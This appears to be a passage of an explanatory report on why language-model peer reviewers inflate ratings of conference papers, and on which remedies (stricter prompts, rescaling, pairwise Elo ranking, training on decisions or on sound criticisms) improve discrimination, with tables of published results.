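The missing experiment would have every checkpoint of an open model rate the same papers with the same prompt and scale. The papers should be newer than the training data and include rejected ones. At each stage, researchers would measure the average rating relative to human reviewers, how steeply ratings rise with a held-out human rating, and the AUC for separating accepted from rejected papers. The last two measures are needed because the explanations differ mainly in what they predict for them.

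| Explanation | Average rating | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward praise | Rises with preference training | About the same | About the same |
| The model imitates courteous answers | Rises with SFT | May fall | May fall |
| The model overestimates the average submission | High from the base model on | About the same | About the same |
| The model learns little from the paper | No consistent change | Low at every stage | Low at every stage |
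| Training narrows the range of outputs | May rise or fall | Falls with reinforcement learning | Falls as ties become common |

More than one explanation may be true, so the results might reflect a mixture of them. With 500 papers, the change in average rating between two checkpoints would be easy to measure. If the changes in individual papers' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.04. A change in AUC would be harder to measure. With 250 accepted and 250 rejected papers, an AUC near 0.6 would have a margin of error of about ±0.05, so a small decline in the model's ability to distinguish accepted from rejected papers could go unnoticed.

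No published study appears to have compared a model's reviews before and after preference training. SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would be suitable for this, since their checkpoints are public. Akella and colleagues had a larger Tülu 3 model rate papers, but they didn't compare its training stages.

The nearest attempt, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions as judges on three tasks, including peer review. At 12 billion parameters, the tuned version passed a basic check on all three tasks, but the base model failed it on all three, even when the researchers used the probability-weighted average of its possible ratings instead of a single answer. Any difference between the two could therefore arise because only one could do the task, so the researchers did not attribute their results to training. Comparing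 the SFT checkpoint with the one after preference training is safer, since both can follow instructions.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and asked each version which of two short stories was better. Training made the models' own writing more predictable, but none of the trained judges came to prefer the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. Because the judges only chose between stories, the experiment could not show whether training made them more lenient toward all stories.

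Even a clear rise in ratings after preference training would not show which part of the training caused it. To find out, researchers could run preference training twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with the original pairs and once without those in which people preferred the more flattering answer. If both models gave weak papers the same high ratings, the raters' preference for flattery would not be the cause.

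## Which remedies restore discrimination and which only lower scores

Organisers can correct for a model's leniency without knowing its cause, as long as they know what the correction changes. Some corrections change only how many papers pass, while others raise the AUC, which helps the conference choose better papers.

### Stricter instructions

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be harsher. The GPT-5-mini study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared three prompts on its ICLR 2023 papers. The main prompt included six reference papers, one for each permitted rating, each chosen because all its human reviewers had given it that rating. It told the model to give a paper a rating only if the paper was better than the reference paper for that rating. The second prompt left out the reference papers. The third told the model to act as the most critical member of a leading programme committee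 and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed.

The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published distributions. The "highest possible AUC" is the AUC if accepted papers had received the highest of the model's ratings.

| | With reference papers | Without reference papers | "Tough evaluator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 3 | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Rated 5 | 15% | 2% | 13% |
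| Rated 6 | 32% | 31% | 73% |
| Rated 8 | 50% | 66% | 7% |
| Average rating | 6.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Rated 6 or higher | 82% | 97% | 80% |
| Highest possible AUC | about 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

With the tough prompt, the model's average rating was a full point lower than with reference papers, but the model rejected almost no more papers. The prompt mostly turned 8s into 6s, which are still votes to accept on ICLR's older scale. The model also gave nearly three-quarters of the papers the same rating, which limits how well the ratings could separate them. The study doesn't report the actual AUC for any prompt, so we can't tell whether the reference papers improved the model's judgement or only spread out its ratings.

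Even with reference papers, GPT-5-mini was lenient. Its ratings averaged 6.86 across all 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. The study reports that the model would have accepted 95.8% of the rejected ICLR papers, but this counts a rating of 5 as an acceptance. With ICLR's threshold of 6, the figure could be as low as about 64%.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) measured how stricter prompts affect accuracy. Models predicted ICLR's decisions on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would be right half the time. The critical prompts told the model to be wary of overstated claims and to prefer rejection when uncertain. The table shows some of the results for models that read the papers as text.

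| Model and prompt | Accepted papers it accepted | Rejected papers it accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 99.4% | 99.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, critical | 97.9% | 95.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, critical, with a full review form | 67.3% | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with two examples of rejected papers | 2.8% | 2.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 70.2% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
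| Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical | 26.1% | 24.3% | 50.9% |

Qwen's acceptance rate ranged from below 3% to 99% depending on the prompt, but with every prompt it accepted good and bad papers at almost the same rate. A critical prompt with a review form brought the acceptance rate much closer to the correct 50% without making the verdicts any more accurate. Majority votes over five answers and a simulated debate between an advocate and a critic didn't help much either.

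An instruction can still improve discrimination if it makes the model examine the paper differently. Alharbi's one-sentence instruction to cross-check claims nearly doubled the share of planted errors the models found. The Agents4Science organisers also tuned their prompt to rank papers better, not to lower the average score.

### Rescaling scores to match human ones

A conference could also leave the model alone and adjust its ratings afterwards. The usual method replaces each score *s* with

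*s*′ = human mean + (human standard deviation / model standard deviation) × (*s* − model mean).

The new scores have the same average and spread as human scores, which corrects both inflation and a narrow range. But the formula keeps papers in the same order, and equal scores stay equal, so the AUC does not change.

Rescaling can't restore the lost slope because it stretches the noise as well. The compressed reviewer in the earlier numerical example had a spread of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 points between weak and strong papers. Multiplying its scores by three raises its spread to 1.5, matching the human reviewers, but widens the gap to only 0.6 points, compared with 2 for the human reviewers.

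Matching the human spread can make individual ratings less accurate. If rescaled scores correlate with human scores at ρ, and human scores have variance σ², the average squared difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Giving every paper the human average has an average squared difference of σ², which is smaller whenever ρ is below 0.5. Scores that correlate weakly with human scores are therefore more accurate when they stay close to the average, and rescaling can spread them too far from it. At a correlation of 0.2, the rescaled scores have 1.6 times the squared error of giving every paper the average.

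Rescaling helps when a model ranks papers moderately well but puts almost all of them on one side of a fixed threshold. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes this pattern in GPT-4o mini, which rated 232 ICLR 2025 papers from 1 to 10 after reading only their titles and abstracts. It gave 97% of them a rating between 6 and 8. With the threshold at 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had rated below 6, although its AUC was 0.68.

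Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions with scores, then raised the threshold until the model rejected 59.5% of them, the share that humans had rated below 6. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), rose from 0.004 to 0.112. At these rates, a κ of 0.112 means that the model passed about 47% of the papers that humans rated 6 or higher and 36% of the rest. Its decisions matched the human ratings about 57% of the time, slightly less than the 59.5% it would have matched by rejecting every paper.

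The new threshold let the model use what little discriminating power it already had. Huang and Zhou also knew the correct rejection rate, whereas a conference would have to estimate it from earlier years. Like the statistical correction for judges of student programs, this method can fix the overall rate without revealing which verdicts are wrong.

### Comparing papers in pairs

Organisers can show a model two papers and ask which is better, instead of asking for a rating. The reviewer's *a* then cancels out, so a generous reviewer and a harsh one give the same answer. Pairwise comparison also avoids rounding, so a model that would rate both papers 7 may still be able to rank them. But *b* and the noise remain, so comparison can't supply information that the reviewer failed to get from the papers.

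To turn the answers into a ranking, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model again, this time to find the quality scores that best explain which paper beat which. Elo ratings, best known from chess, do something similar one comparison at a time. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Beating an equally rated paper earns 16 points, but beating one rated 400 points higher earns about 29.

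Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report the most encouraging result in *From Replication to Redesign* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs drawn from 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, selected as many of the top-ranked papers as the conference had accepted, and checked how often other researchers later cited them.

| Method of selection | Average citations of selected papers |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 |
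| GPT-4o mini, ratings | 11.4 |
| Human decisions | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise comparisons | 20.0 |

Ratings did poorly partly because most of them were a 6 or a 7. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. Each paper's rating came from three reviews and a meta-review, while the ranking needed around 100,000 comparisons, or 14 per submission, to get close to its best result. With 1,000 comparisons, the ranking did about as well as random selection. A fairer test would average several ratings of each paper, using the same total computation as the ranking, which would also break many of the ties.

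Citations aren't the same as quality, because papers on popular subjects get more of them. The ranking selected more applied papers and far fewer theoretical ones than the conference did. It selected 12% of learning theory submissions, while human reviewers accepted 50%. Its selections also covered less novel topics and came more often from a small number of prestigious institutions.

The ranking accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR 2024 had accepted, 10 percentage points more than random selection would have, since the conference accepted 31% of submissions. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly on par with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the second committee accepted 48% of the papers accepted by the first. But the NeurIPS acceptance rate was only about 26%, so the second committee beat chance by about 22 points.

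Comparing papers ordered them no better than rating them directly, measured against human scores. On Huang and Zhou's 232 papers, GPT-4o mini's AUC was 0.67 with Elo ratings and 0.68 with direct ratings. At the fixed threshold, the Elo ratings led it to reject 66.4% of the papers that humans had rated below 6, compared with 4.3% for direct ratings, partly because Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10, which moved many below 6. On the full set of submissions, when each method rejected the correct share of papers, direct ratings reached a κ of 0.112 and Elo 0.079, although Elo used about four times as many calls to the model.

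The two studies don't contradict each other, because they showed the model different amounts of each paper and measured success differently. Comparing papers clearly removes the need to calibrate an absolute scale, but it is still unclear whether it orders papers better than direct ratings that use the same amount of compute. *APRES* (2026) had a model compare papers up to 20,000 times and found that the share of accepted papers rose steadily with the resulting rating, but it didn't compare this ranking with one based on direct ratings.

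### Training on conference decisions

Further training can change which features of a paper affect a model's verdict, so unlike rescaling it can raise the AUC. Konan and colleagues trained small models on about 25,000 anonymised ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to answer "Accept" or "Reject" directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning first and received a reward of 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for the right format.

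The table gives results on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, again with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. For the Qwen models, the AUC is calculated from the probability they assigned to acceptance rather than from their verdicts.

| System | Accuracy | AUC | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (page images), untrained | 54.1% | 0.551 | 72% |
| The same model, supervised | 68.3% | 0.736 | 51% |
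| The same model, reinforcement learning | 55.0% | 0.517 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text), untrained | 49.9% | 0.496 | 99.9% |
| The same model, supervised | 66.0% | 0.721 | 47% |
| The same model, reinforcement learning | 56.1% | 0.517 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (page images), prompted | 65.6% | 0.672 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (agent, text and images), prompted | 61.2% | 0.711 | 27% |

Supervised training corrected the acceptance rate and improved the ranking, which changing the threshold could not have done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked papers better than Gemini 3 Flash but was less accurate, because it accepted only 27% of them. A lower threshold would probably help Claude, but it wouldn't help an untrained model with an AUC near 0.5.

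Reinforcement learning left most of the leniency in place. The models could get a fifth of the reward just for correct formatting, and a single right-or-wrong signal gives little information about which part of a long chain of reasoning was wrong. The result covers only one reward and two 7-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't rule out training a good reviewer with reinforcement learning.

The supervised models may have learned as much about what accepted papers look like as about what makes research sound. A simple statistical model using features such as length and number of references predicted 61.1% of decisions correctly. When Konan and colleagues shrank all the pages of each paper into one image, the untrained model could read only about 30% of the text, but a version trained on such images still predicted 66.1% of decisions correctly. A model can therefore predict conference decisions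 without checking a paper's claims, as OpenReviewer did with ratings.

The models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that of the papers they gave a 70% chance of acceptance, about 70% were accepted. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated and actual rates. It was 0.049 on the balanced test set for the model that read page images. Konan and colleagues reduced it to 0.031 by dividing the log-odds of acceptance by a constant fitted on separate papers.

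The probabilities also have to reflect the acceptance rate at a real conference, which is lower than in the balanced set. If a share π of submissions is accepted, the correction adds ln(π/(1 − π)) to the log-odds. With π at 31%, a paper with a 70% chance of acceptance on the balanced set has a 51% chance at the conference. This correction lowered the calibration error on a realistic mix of papers from 0.127 to 0.023. With the correction, the model's "accept" verdicts were right 47% of the time and its "reject" verdicts 82%.

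Calibration, like rescaling, leaves the order of the papers unchanged, but it shows which predictions deserve trust. On the balanced set, the model was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the papers, and it was right about nearly 80% of those. Its accuracy was close to chance on papers with middling human ratings, where area chairs most need help.

Konan and colleagues also gave the model's predictions to Claude as it reviewed 500 ICLR papers. Claude's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, but rejecting every paper would have been 70% accurate. The papers that Claude switched from reject to accept are better evidence that the predictions contained useful information. Half of them had been accepted, compared with 30% of all 500.

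### Training on sound criticisms

*PaperCritic* trains a model to find real problems in a paper without predicting a rating or a decision. A criticism counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim of the paper. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that are good, and recall is the share of known good criticisms that the model finds. The reward is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

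The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate good criticisms. From that supervised version, they trained one model by DPO and others by reinforcement learning with different rewards. On 100 ICLR papers, the model rewarded for F1 scored 45.1 out of 100. The supervised version, the DPO version and two versions trained with other rewards scored between 16.6 and 23.7. Claude Opus 5, without special training, scored 39.1.

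The reward mattered more than the training method. Reinforcement learning helped much less when it rewarded a review for resembling a good one, or for beating a human review in a comparison, than when the reward came from checking each criticism. The improvement also carried over to 50 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, where F1 was 22.7 before training, 26.8 after supervised training and 58.7 after reinforcement learning.

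One experiment shows how such training could produce a reviewer that is harsher but no more discerning. Without a reward for correct premises, the model still found about half the known good criticisms, but its precision fell from 47.4% to 13.1%, so most of its criticisms were wrong or unimportant. Its reviews would seem severe, but strong papers would receive unfounded objections just as weak papers would.

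*PaperCritic* doesn't rate papers, so its effect on AUC is unknown. A natural test would be to count the sound, serious criticisms it makes of each paper and check whether rejected papers receive more than accepted ones.

### Past decisions as the standard of truth

Each of these training methods can only be as good as the standard it learns from. PaperScorer is trained to match conference decisions, while models trained on human reviews, such as those in *Re²*, learn from reviewers' opinions. In both cases, when a model correctly identifies a fatal flaw in an accepted paper, its answer counts as wrong, and training discourages it from reporting such flaws.

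Noise in past decisions also limits how accurate a model can appear. Suppose each paper has a probability *p* of being accepted by a randomly chosen committee. Two committees then disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the best possible prediction is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Konan and colleagues fitted this statistical model to the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on about 23% of papers. They estimated that no predictor could be right more than about 80% of the time on a balanced set. By that estimate, the supervised model's 68% accuracy is 18 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 30, though a single experiment is a weak basis for the limit.

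Conferences also change over time and differ from one another. Among models that read page images, those trained only on papers up to 2025 were about four percentage points less accurate on 2026 papers than those whose training included some 2026 decisions. When Konan and colleagues tested an ICLR-trained model on papers from other conferences, it accepted only half of the papers those conferences had accepted. Adjusting its threshold only replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. Because many recent reviews contain a language model's judgement, training on the latest decisions could also pass the leniency of older models on to a new one.

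*PaperCritic* does not treat decisions as the truth, but it relies on GPT-5.4 to judge which criticisms are good. GPT-5.4 agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Yet language models wrote 73% of the criticisms it judged sound and serious, and humans wrote 81% of those it judged clearly or possibly unsound. The models may have been better critics, or GPT-5.4 may favour the models' writing style. Planted errors would avoid this problem, but only for the kinds of fault that researchers can plant.

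### A stricter threshold and a better-informed reviewer

The earlier example, with 300 strong papers among 1,000 submissions, shows how much each kind of remedy can achieve. Suppose a better-informed reviewer notices more flaws in weak papers than the compressed reviewer does, which lowers those papers' average score from 6.9 to 6.6 and changes nothing else.

| Reviewer | AUC | Threshold | Papers accepted | Strong papers among them |
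|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.61 | 5.5 | 998 | 300 (30%) |
| Compressed | 0.61 | 7.23 | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Compressed | 0.61 | 7.61 | 100 | 46 (46%) |
| Better informed | 0.76 | 5.5 | 990 | 300 (30%) |
| Better informed | 0.76 | 7.03 | 300 | 166 (55%) |

With the original threshold of 5.5, the better-informed reviewer looks almost as lenient as the compressed one, and the conference gains nothing from the extra information. Once the conference sets each reviewer's threshold to accept 300 papers, the better-informed reviewer finds 46 more strong papers. The human reviewers in the same example found 189 strong papers.

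Raising the acceptance threshold can't make up the difference for the compressed reviewer. For 55% of the papers it accepts to be strong, the threshold would have to rise to about 8.1, and the conference would then accept only about ten of the 1,000 submissions.

The improvement would barely show in average ratings. Over all submissions, the average is 6.75 for the better-informed reviewer and 6.96 for the compressed reviewer. By that measure, a prompt that took a full point off every rating would look like a much stronger remedy, but it would leave the AUC at 0.61.
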